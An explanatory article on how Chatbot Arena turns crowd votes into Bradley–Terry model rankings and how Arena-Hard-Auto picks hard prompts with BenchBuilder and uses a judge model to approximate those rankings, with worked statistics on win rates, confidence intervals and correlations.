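# Crowdsourced arenas and automatic benchmarks such as Arena-Hard: how each ranks language models and how well the rankings agree

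## What are arenas and automatic benchmarks, and why does one copy the other?

Arenas and automatic benchmarks are two ways of ranking large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An arena is a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best-known one, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In an automatic benchmark such as Arena-Hard-Auto, every model answers the same fixed list of questions, and another language model, the judge model, decides which of two answers is better. The benchmark's designers compare its ranking with the arena voters' ranking, and the more closely the two match, the more they trust the benchmark.

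### One prompt on both routes

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model, such as a request for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters and numbers.

A visitor who types a prompt into Arena sees two answers side by side, from models that the site picks and whose names it hides. The visitor can judge the answers on any grounds, without giving reasons, and can keep chatting with both models before deciding. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for a comparison rather than a score because a large crowd of strangers will not share a scoring scale. Each comparison, with its vote, is called a battle. The site feeds all its battles into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that uses wins and losses to give each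 language model a single strength score.

In an automatic benchmark, a judge model takes the visitor's place. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which describes Arena-Hard-Auto, shows this same prompt with answers from GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, along with the judge's full verdict. The judge is instructed to answer the prompt itself before looking for mistakes in the other answers, so it first composed its own tune. It then found GPT-4's melody closer to the traditional form and GPT-3.5-Turbo's more basic, objected to a rest in the latter, and declared GPT-4's answer slightly better. "Slightly better" is one of five possible verdicts, which range from a clear win for one answer, through a tie, to a clear win for the other. In the benchmark itself, one of the two answers always comes from the same baseline model, and the judge sees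 each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever answer comes first.

The judge concluded that neither answer contained a significant mistake, but it missed a fault in both tunes. Each tune is marked as having four beats to the bar, while GPT-4's bars have two and GPT-3.5-Turbo's have three. A visitor who does not read music would probably have missed this too.

### Answer keys, win rates and the bootstrap

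A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, so that results for different models are comparable. Most benchmarks for language models come with an answer key. In MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, a program compares the model's answers with the correct ones, and the score is the share it got right. Other prompts, such as a request to write a folk tune, are open-ended, meaning that many different answers are acceptable and some are better than others. Someone or something has to judge those answers.

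*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that two models with similar scores on MMLU can differ widely on open-ended questions. It compares LLaMA-13B, which had no training for conversation, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on chats. When given an MMLU question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, both answered correctly that the money supply rises. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs, while LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna scores 52.1 on the whole of MMLU and LLaMA scores 47.0. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4 marked out of ten, Vicuna scores 6.39 and LLaMA 2.61.

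That is good evidence that an answer key misses something users care about, though it is less clear what. In the same experiments, training a smaller model on about 3,000 chosen conversations raised its score on the open-ended questions from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a style that GPT-4 and, roughly speaking, people prefer.

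When there is no answer key, the basic measure is the win rate, the share of battles a model wins, either against one opponent or on average over several. Arena-Hard-Auto reports each model's win rate against a baseline model, so the baseline's own win rate is exactly 50%.

A win rate depends partly on luck. Suppose a model wins six of ten battles, a win rate of 60%. On ten other prompts it might have won four, or eight. The bootstrap estimates this spread from the ten results. It draws one result at random, puts it back, and repeats until it has drawn ten. One round might give seven wins, the next five. After a thousand rounds, it discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the win rates. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the data. Here it runs from 30% to 90%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is better than its opponent.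 With 600 wins in 1,000 battles, the same method gives roughly 57% to 63%.

Li and colleagues' leaderboard puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.3% and GPT-4o at 79.2%, each give or take about two points, so the gap is too small to rank one above the other. Claude 3 Opus, at 60.4%, is clearly behind both. These bootstrap intervals account only for chance in which battles were sampled. If a judge model consistently favored long answers, the interval could be narrow but centered on a skewed score.

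### How the two benchmarks came about

Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the research collective LMSYS. The blog post that launched the site on 3 May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), included a ranking based on about a week of votes. In June 2023 the same group introduced MT-Bench, an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 marked models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. The group wrote the questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) had columns for the arena rating (from 42,000 votes), the MT-Bench score and the MMLU score.

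The case for using a model as the judge rests largely on an experiment in the MT-Bench paper. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. People usually quote these figures, which leave out more than a third of the comparisons. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 still did as well as a second human, but humans often disagreed with each other.

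Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. People most need a ranking for the close pairs. But these figures are for single votes, and a ranking averages hundreds or thousands of them, so much of the disagreement can cancel out if it is random.

MT-Bench soon proved too coarse. By the count in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), it could put fewer than a quarter of the pairs among 20 leading models in a statistically clear order. That post, of 19 April 2024, introduced Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 as the remedy. It has 500 difficult prompts that real users had typed into the arena and that an automated procedure, later named BenchBuilder, had picked out. A second version, v2.0, followed in 2025. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for rerunning such benchmarks, lists the main settings of all three:

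| Benchmark | Appeared | Prompts | Fixed opponent | Original judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | June 2023 | 80, two turns each | none when the judge gives marks out of ten | GPT-4 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | April 2024 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 | 2025 | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

Scores from Arena-Hard v0.1 and v2.0 are not comparable because a score of 50% means parity with a different model in each. On v0.1 that model is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and on the hard prompts of v2.0 it is a much stronger model from January 2025.

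The arena changed its name twice and became a business. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and became known as LMArena. Its founders announced a company on 17 April 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. In the announcement, LMArena promised to stay neutral and said it expected AI companies, including those whose models it ranks, to want its evaluation services. It shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, when it had more than five million monthly users. By June its paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The company that publishes the ranking now depends on selling evaluations, and the firms it ranks are likely customers.

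### Why developers want a copy

When Arena-Hard-Auto appeared, the most obvious reason to want a substitute for the arena was how long it took to collect enough votes. In early 2024 the arena collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for more than 50 models, and the average model had about 8,000 votes. Each vote compares two models, so 1,500 votes a day split equally among 50 models would give each about 60 battles a day, and a new model would need more than four months to reach 8,000. The real wait was shorter, because the site directed more votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results and traffic jumped whenever a new model arrived. Arena's audience is larger now, so the wait should matter less.

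In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues object that arena feedback also "cannot be applied offline to new models". More traffic does not solve this problem, because each vote compares two particular answers. During training, a developer saves a series of checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model, and wants to know which is best. Each checkpoint writes new answers, so the millions of existing votes do not help. An automatic benchmark can test every checkpoint without volunteers. Li and colleagues put the price at about $20 per model (the April 2024 post had said $25), so thirty checkpoints would cost around $600.

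A developer could instead use a test with an answer key, which is cheap to run but expensive to write well. Li and colleagues cite a cost of over $120,000 for the 500 expert-level questions of the science exam GPQA. Such a test also leaves out the open-ended requests that make up much of what people ask a chat assistant. Human experts could judge answers to those requests, but they would be too slow and expensive.

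This is also why the automatic benchmark has to copy something. A maths exam has correct answers to mark against, but a list of 500 open-ended prompts and a judge model needs an outside check to show whether the judge's verdicts are meaningful. Arena's votes are the obvious check because they are numerous, public and cast by humans. Largely the same team had also collected them, as five of the eight people who wrote the Arena-Hard paper had worked on the Arena paper too.

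In the April 2024 post, which Arena now hosts, the developers describe the benchmark as a way to forecast the arena's results. They argue that model makers mostly use benchmarks to choose between candidates, not to certify how good a model is, so they need an early and inexpensive estimate of how a model will do in public voting. A good forecast should have high confidence when two models clearly differ and low confidence when they are nearly equal or when it ranks them in the wrong order. Arena-Hard-Auto seems to do well by this standard. The paper's headline figure is a 98.6% correlation with human rankings.

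All of this assumes that the arena ranking is worth reproducing. The post openly treats the arena as "ground truth" because Arena-Hard-Auto and its rivals are advertised as cheap alternatives to it. Chiang and colleagues offer some support for this choice, having found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters and that its prompts were varied and hard enough to tell models apart. But a benchmark judged by its agreement with the arena also gets credit for reproducing the arena's faults. If visitors are swayed by length or a confident tone, a judge model with the same weakness will look more accurate than one without it. Zheng and colleagues had warned in 2023 that their approach largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number. A high correlation with the arena does not show that the arena is right. That takes separate evidence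 on what voters reward and what developers can do to please them.

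## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

Arena looks for the set of scores, one per model, that best fits all the votes. Ranking by win rate would make a model that mostly met weak opponents look better than it is. Arena also cannot rely on direct results for every pair. According to Arena (2026), the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, many of which have never met because older models left the site before newer ones arrived.

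### From a prompt to a counted vote

Chiang and colleagues chose not to offer ready-made prompts, so visitors write their own. The site hides the models' names until the vote, but an answer that mentions a company or a model can still reveal which model wrote it. The site therefore discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT" and "Anthropic". It also ran an OpenAI moderation tool, which flagged 3% of requests as unsafe.

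Another filter looks for visitors with anomalous voting patterns. It compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models and adds up the evidence that the visitor is anomalous. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous ones, whom they had picked out by hand for behaviour such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 anomalous users. They report a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were anomalous.

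Since a redesign in May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new models for the next question and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side. In the data behind LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, and one conversation ran to 118 votes. Gemini models did worse in later votes than in first votes, though less so when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. All these votes count, so a score partly reflects how well a model continues from another model's answer.

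In March 2026 Arena also began turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that visitors in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier answers in the chat came from a model by the same company. Arena now estimates both biases alongside the scores so that they don't count as model strength.

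### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength, written s. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Arena finds the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. If there are only two models and the first won 60 of 100 battles, its best-fitting lead in strength is ln(60/40), or about 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

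With three models, there may be no set of strengths that reproduces every result. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, each in 60 of 100 battles. Strength gaps of 0.405 between A and B and between B and C would match the first two results, but they would predict that A beats C 69% of the time, which is too often. The best fit puts a gap of 0.27 between neighbours and predicts win rates of 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C, and 63% for A over C. The leaderboard would show three evenly spaced models, with no sign of the mismatch.

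The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is a row of data, with +1 in the column for one model, −1 in the column for its opponent and 0 in the columns for all other models. Each model's fitted coefficient is its strength. Extra columns can account for other influences on the vote, and LMArena uses them to adjust for style.

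A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A vote of "both are bad" also favours neither model, so two excellent answers affect the ranking in the same way as two useless ones. Such votes are common. In mid-November 2026 the leading model had 4,273 votes on the main board and 3,309 on Arena's version without ties, so about 23% of its battles had no winner. Leaving out ties widened the gap between first and fourth place from 19 points to 24 but didn't change the order of the top eight.

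### Why Arena gave up online Elo

Until December 2023 the site used Elo, the rating system from chess, in its "online" form, which updates ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose two models both start at 1000, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning once each. The first winner rises to 1016 and its opponent drops to 984. The second game moves the ratings slightly further because the lower-rated model wins. The more recent winner finishes about three points ahead, although the two models have identical records.

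That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, and Arena has the full record of battles, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gives these reasons for moving to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of the games. LMSYS had stabilized the old ratings by replaying the votes in 1,000 shuffled orders, but it used the same shuffles to compute confidence intervals, which came out too wide. The new method gave almost the same ranking with better intervals. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that scores updated after each game never converge to the true strengths, while a fit to all the votes does, provided that such strengths exist.

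The new method works only if models stay the same, but companies can change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS therefore treated dated versions as separate competitors. It had pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Once separated, they scored 1201 and 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the older version. The site had offered them in different months, so a change in visitors or opponents might have explained the gap. LMSYS brought the March version back to check, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. On the Arena board of November 2026, the March version ranks 307th and the June version 318th.

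### What a lead is worth

Arena kept the chess scale. It multiplies each strength by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, and adds a constant. On this scale

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

where R is the Arena score. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 91%. A lead of 100 points means 64%, 15 points about 52%, and 2 points 50.3%. With ties in the data, these "win rates" include half of the ties.

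The votes determine only the differences between scores. If every model gained 500 points, every predicted win rate would stay the same. Arena therefore has to fix one model's score at a chosen value. In LMArena's 2025 analysis, this anchor was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, set at 1114. The anchor makes leaderboards from different months easier to compare, but a score of 1500 still has meaning only relative to the scores of Mixtral and the other models on the board.

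The newest figures cover 23–29 November and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Rank | Model | Arena score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
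| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
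| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

The top-ranked model is expected to win about 54% of its battles against the tenth-ranked, a difference few visitors would notice in their own use. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1305, its expected win rate is only 78%.

### Which pairs meet, and how sure the ranks are

In 2024 the site chose pairs of models by how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about them, which favoured pairs with few votes or unpredictable results. Chiang and colleagues simulated this method using model strengths fitted to past votes. It needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random sampling. For the scores used to rank the models, it needed 16,400 votes compared with 17,200, so it helped the ranking only slightly.

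The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are simpler. Public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, with some adjustments. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. The other battles can pair a public model with an unreleased one that a company is testing. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard.

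Some pairs still meet more often than others, so the regression weights the votes. If the site shows one pair twice as often as another, each vote on the frequent pair counts half as much. Arena states that this keeps scores unbiased however it samples pairs. That seems too strong to me as a general claim, because weighting can't make up for the missing votes between two models that never met. Their relative scores depend on chains of shared opponents.

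The width of a confidence interval depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents of known strength, the 95% interval is roughly ±680/√n points, where n is the number of votes, so halving the interval takes four times as many votes. (The standard error of the strength is 2/√n, and 1.96 × 2 × 173.7 is about 680.) For Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes, this gives ±10.4, and the board shows ±10.

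Confirming a small lead therefore takes a very large number of votes. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ±4, according to IT之家. By the same arithmetic, each would have needed about 230,000 votes to establish a 2-point difference, but they had 27,189 and 72,099. By late November they had fallen to sixth and seventh place because five new models had entered above them, though their own scores had barely changed.

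Arena's actual intervals come from a more careful calculation that uses "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly right. Chiang and colleagues chose this method over the bootstrap because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. In simulations with known strengths, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should.

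The leaderboard then shows two kinds of rank, which Arena defines precisely. The raw rank simply sorts the scores. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

On Arena's mid-November leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with a score of 1507 and an interval from 1501 to 1513. The intervals of the two leading Gemini models began at 1516 and 1517, so its best possible rank was third. Nine other models reached about 1501 or higher, so its worst was tenth. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model with 3,995 votes, was 24th, but its rank could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th, so headlines about a new model's exact place deserve little weight.

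Arena cautiously treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. In the late-November table, the intervals of Muse Wonder (1512 ±6) and Claude Fable 5 (1504 ±4) overlap. But if their errors are independent, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is only about 7 points, so the difference is just large enough to separate them. The rule can also separate models wrongly, because about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals should miss the true score by chance. A strict guarantee about ranks requires wider intervals that hold for all models at once, which Chiang and colleagues also calculated.

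### What visitors ask, and the category rankings

The scores would mean little if visitors all asked similar questions, so Chiang and colleagues checked how varied the prompts were. They turned each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, compressed the list to five numbers, and grouped prompts with similar numbers. GPT-4-Turbo then named each group from ten examples. The 600 groups included poetry, coding, maths and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

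This is good evidence that the prompts are varied, but they could still be unusual. According to the paper, most visitors are probably hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models, and their prompts may not resemble professional use. The mix of languages has also changed. English made up 77% of conversations in the data up to January 2024 and slightly more than half in LMArena's 2025 data.

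To rank models in a category, Arena fits the same statistical model to only the votes on prompts in that category. A language model labels the prompts, and one prompt can have several labels. In the 2025 data, 37% of prompts were labelled as hard, 26% as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as maths. The labels are imperfect. When LMArena replaced the labelling model, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" fell sharply, largely because the new model was stricter. Judged against reference labels from four other language models, 57% of the old model's instruction-following labels were correct, compared with 89% of the new model's, but the new model also missed more of the prompts that belonged in the category.

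Scores computed from smaller subsets of votes have wider intervals. In one Arena category, the leading model scored 1564 ±25 from 605 votes. The software and IT services category had far more votes, 3,086,586 on 22 November, yet Arena shows its top two models one point apart.

Arena's web development board uses separate battles and has its own scale, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the text board. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the web development board with 1822 and has 1502 on the text board, but the 320-point difference does not measure how much better it is at building websites than at text tasks.

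### One strength for every task

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength for all prompts. This is a rough approximation, because one model's advantage over another can vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic give only a rough estimate, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

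An overall score averages over such differences, so it depends on what visitors ask. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of coding battles and 40% of all others. If a quarter of prompts are about coding, X wins 47.5% of battles and ranks below Y. If half are about coding, X wins 55% and ranks above Y. LMArena found that the share of coding prompts had risen substantially by mid-2025, and such a shift can reorder two models even if neither has changed.

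## How are the prompts of an automatic benchmark chosen?

Unlike an arena, where the mix of prompts changes with the visitors, an automatic benchmark has a fixed set of a few hundred prompts that must represent hundreds of thousands. For Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1, language models did most of the selection through a procedure called BenchBuilder.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

BenchBuilder began with 200,000 prompts from Arena. Li and colleagues first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. Duplicates are common in this data. When Arena cleaned up its own votes, it capped each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences, and this alone removed 8.6% of the votes (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*).

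The next step grouped the remaining prompts into more than 4,000 topics by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Chiang and colleagues had similarly grouped Arena's prompts by topic to check how varied they were.

Some topics group prompts that have little in common. In *arena hard auto v0.1*, the public file of the benchmark's prompts, the topic "ABC Sequence Puzzles & Groups" contains both a request for a folk tune in ABC notation and a C++ puzzle about three cards marked a, b and c. The two prompts share little except the letters. An occasional grouping like this does little harm, because the topics are meant to spread the benchmark over many subjects.

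A language model then gave every prompt a score from 0 to 7 for the number of desirable qualities it had. The published accounts differ slightly on the cut-offs. *BenchBuilder*, the instructions that accompany the code, describes two passes. The designers first scored everything with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was cheap, and dropped prompts that scored below 5 and whole topics that averaged below 3. They then rescored the rest with GPT-4-Turbo and kept only prompts that scored at least 6, in topics that averaged at least 6. Arena's April 2024 post mentions the topic average of 6 but no minimum for single prompts, while the sample command in the instructions sets the topic minimum at 3. This difference matters to anyone who reruns the procedure, because a topic minimum of 6 admits only topics in which nearly every prompt is demanding, while a minimum of 3 would also admit a hard prompt from a topic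 of mostly easy ones.

According to the post, 250 topics passed, and the designers drew two prompts at random from each. The resulting 500 prompts were one in 400 of those they had started with. Because each topic contributed two prompts no matter how many people had asked about it, the benchmark does not reflect what users ask most, even among hard prompts.

The resulting prompts vary widely in length. EvalScope's *arena_hard* gives an average of 406 characters and a range from 29 to 9,140. Besides code and mathematics, the prompts include a request for the stages of building a house, with the trades in order, and one for a sad, slow chord progression in C major.

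### Seven yes-or-no questions

The score is a simple count. The annotator, meaning the language model that labels the prompts, decides whether each of these qualities is present:

- **Specificity:** the prompt asks for a specific output.
- **Domain knowledge:** it covers one or more particular fields.
- **Complexity:** it has several components, variables or levels of reasoning.
- **Problem-solving:** the model has to work actively on a problem.
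- **Creativity:** the task calls for some originality.
- **Technical accuracy:** the answer has to be technically correct.
- **Real-world application:** the prompt relates to practical use.

In the paper's examples, a greeting has none of the seven, and a request for a program that detects faces in a video has all of them. The post on hard prompts, which uses the same list, fills in the steps between:

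| Prompt, in paraphrase | Score | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 0 | none |
| What is cake? | 1 | real-world |
| Ten sentences that end in "apple" | 3 | specificity, creativity, real-world |
| Opening of a story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s | 3 | specificity, creativity, real-world |
| Recipe for a hydroponic solution for lettuce, with exact amounts | 6 | all but creativity |
| Step-by-step solution of a definite integral | 6 | all but creativity |
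| Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | 7 | all |

Some of these labels are generous. Every prompt in the table except the greeting gets credit for real-world application, even the request for ten sentences ending in "apple", which has little obvious practical use. Across more than a million Arena prompts, Li and colleagues found that specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common qualities, while problem-solving and complexity were relatively rare. The rarer qualities therefore do the most to distinguish prompts, since a quality that nearly every prompt has separates few of them.

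The count also measures how demanding a request looks, not how often models fail at it. Arena's visitors like to ask how many r's there are in "strawberry", which most models got wrong in 2024. That question would probably score low because it requires no specialist knowledge and has few parts.

### Whether the selection helps

To test the procedure, Li and colleagues compared their 500 prompts with two sets of 500 drawn at random from Arena. They ranked the same 20 models with each set, then compared each ranking with Arena's by Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings have the same order. The correlation was 94.7% for the selected prompts, and 64.7% and 72.5% for the two random sets.

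The hand-picked set probably agrees better with Arena, even though a random sample is much closer to what Arena's voters judge, because easy prompts do little to separate models. Suppose a stronger model wins 70% of battles on demanding prompts and 50% on all others, and one prompt in five is demanding. On 500 random prompts it should win about 54%, with a margin of error of more than four points either way, so the results could easily fail to show its lead. On 500 demanding prompts it should win about 70%, which is well outside the margin of error. It would take about 15,000 random prompts to show the lead as clearly. The gap of almost eight points between the two random sets also suggests that luck played a large part in their results.

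Arena's post reports a more direct check of the scores. The developers drew 50 prompts at each score, had GPT-4 and Llama-70B answer them, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate rose strongly with the score. The same trend appeared between Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, and between Mistral Large and Mixtral. With only 50 prompts per score, a single win rate can be off by 14 points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from one score to the next.

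GPT-4-Turbo both scored the prompts and judged the answers, so the method is partly circular. The model may favour the kinds of task on which its own family does well, and the post acknowledges that using models to select prompts could bias the selection. However, the hard prompts also revealed a difference between models when people judged the answers. In Arena visitors' votes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was about level with GPT-4-0314 on all English prompts but ranked well below it on prompts that scored 6 or more.

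The procedure also worked on prompts from outside Arena. The developers used BenchBuilder to pick 250 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and called the resulting benchmark Wild-Hard-Auto. They compared it with 250 random WildChat prompts on ten models. According to *BenchBuilder*, the ranking from the selected prompts had a Spearman correlation of 93.6% with the reference ranking, and the ranking from the random prompts had 38.2%. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, was 85.5% for the selected prompts and 27.3% for the random ones. These values fit a list of eleven models, presumably the ten plus the baseline. If so, the ranking from the selected prompts had 51 of 55 pairs in the reference order and the ranking from the random prompts had 35, when guessing would get about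 27 or 28. Eleven models are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is very wide.

BenchBuilder can score prompts without OpenAI's models. For Arena's hard-prompts category, the developers used the open-weight model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to label more than a million prompts. About 20% scored 6 or more, close to the 17.9% in the paper's sample of 75,000 Arena prompts.

Models can produce similar totals and still disagree about individual prompts. LMArena's test of its old and new labelling models also covered the "hard" label, and its reference counted a prompt as hard if at least two of the four other models did. Of the prompts that Llama labelled hard, 77% were hard by the reference, and it missed about half of the prompts that the reference counted as hard. For DeepSeek-V3, which replaced it, 79% of the prompts it labelled hard were correct, and it missed 40%. Both models labelled mathematics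 prompts with over 96% accuracy, so the difficulty is that "hard" is a vaguer category. Missed prompts matter little for building a benchmark, because the pool is enormous and only 500 are needed. Wrongly admitted prompts matter more, but the requirement that a prompt's whole topic also score highly should remove many of them.

### Separating models or representing users

If 17.9% of Arena prompts score 6 or more, about four-fifths were ineligible for the benchmark. Excluding most of the ordinary requests made the differences between models in the ranking clearer.

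A prompt must score at least 6 to be kept, so it can lack only one of the qualities. Technical questions usually lack only creativity, so they pass, as the lettuce recipe and the integral did. A request for a short story rarely needs technical accuracy or problem-solving, and a prompt that lacks both can score at most 5, however difficult the story is to write well. Some creative requests still passed, such as the folk tune, perhaps because musical notation counts as technical. Arena's post accurately describes the selected prompts as "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries".

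Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) criticised this balance in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*. By their breakdown, v0.1 gives extra weight to coding and mathematics and limits general chat to 30% of the prompts. It has few prompts on law or medicine and none in languages other than English, so its score would be of little use to a hospital choosing a model to answer medical questions in Hungarian.

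Raju and colleagues instead began by choosing the fields and languages they wanted to cover. They labelled a small set of example prompts by hand and trained a classifier to sort a large pool of public prompts into these categories. They then took about 100 prompts from each category and removed bad ones by hand, which left 1,573 prompts in 14 categories. On ten models, this set gave a statistically clear order for 84% of model pairs, compared with 80% for Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1. So a broad set of prompts can apparently separate models well too. But this set had three times as many prompts, and they used a different judge and baseline, so the four-point advantage may have little to do with how they chose the prompts.

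The tilt towards technical work helps a company choosing a coding assistant, but it is a problem when the benchmark's designers validate it against Arena's ranking of models on all English prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with GPT-4-0314 in that ranking but well behind it on hard prompts, so a good test of hard prompts should disagree with the overall ranking about this pair. The benchmark could still correlate highly with that ranking because the models that led on technical questions in early 2024 mostly led on other questions too. A model trained only for code could lead on technical questions without leading on the others.

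Users have also moved towards harder prompts. About 37% of the prompts in LMArena's data from mid-2025 are labelled "hard", compared with about 20% in 2024. Part of the increase comes from switching the model that labels the prompts from Llama to DeepSeek-V3. Based on LMArena's own test figures, DeepSeek-V3 would label about a fifth more prompts as hard than Llama would in the same data, which would raise the 2024 figure from 20% to 24%. The rest of the increase probably reflects a real change in what users ask.

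### What version 2.0 contains

The second version, from 2025, went further in the same direction. It has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) divides the hard prompts into 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, which leaves none on other subjects. By comparison, LMArena labelled 26% of its visitors' prompts as coding and only 7% as mathematics in mid-2025.

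The creative writing prompts bring back a kind of prompt that the seven qualities had filtered out. They don't balance the hard prompts, though, because each part has its own baseline model, so a reader who sees a v2.0 score needs to know which part it comes from. The hard prompts now cover only code and mathematics, and a difficult legal question fits in neither part.

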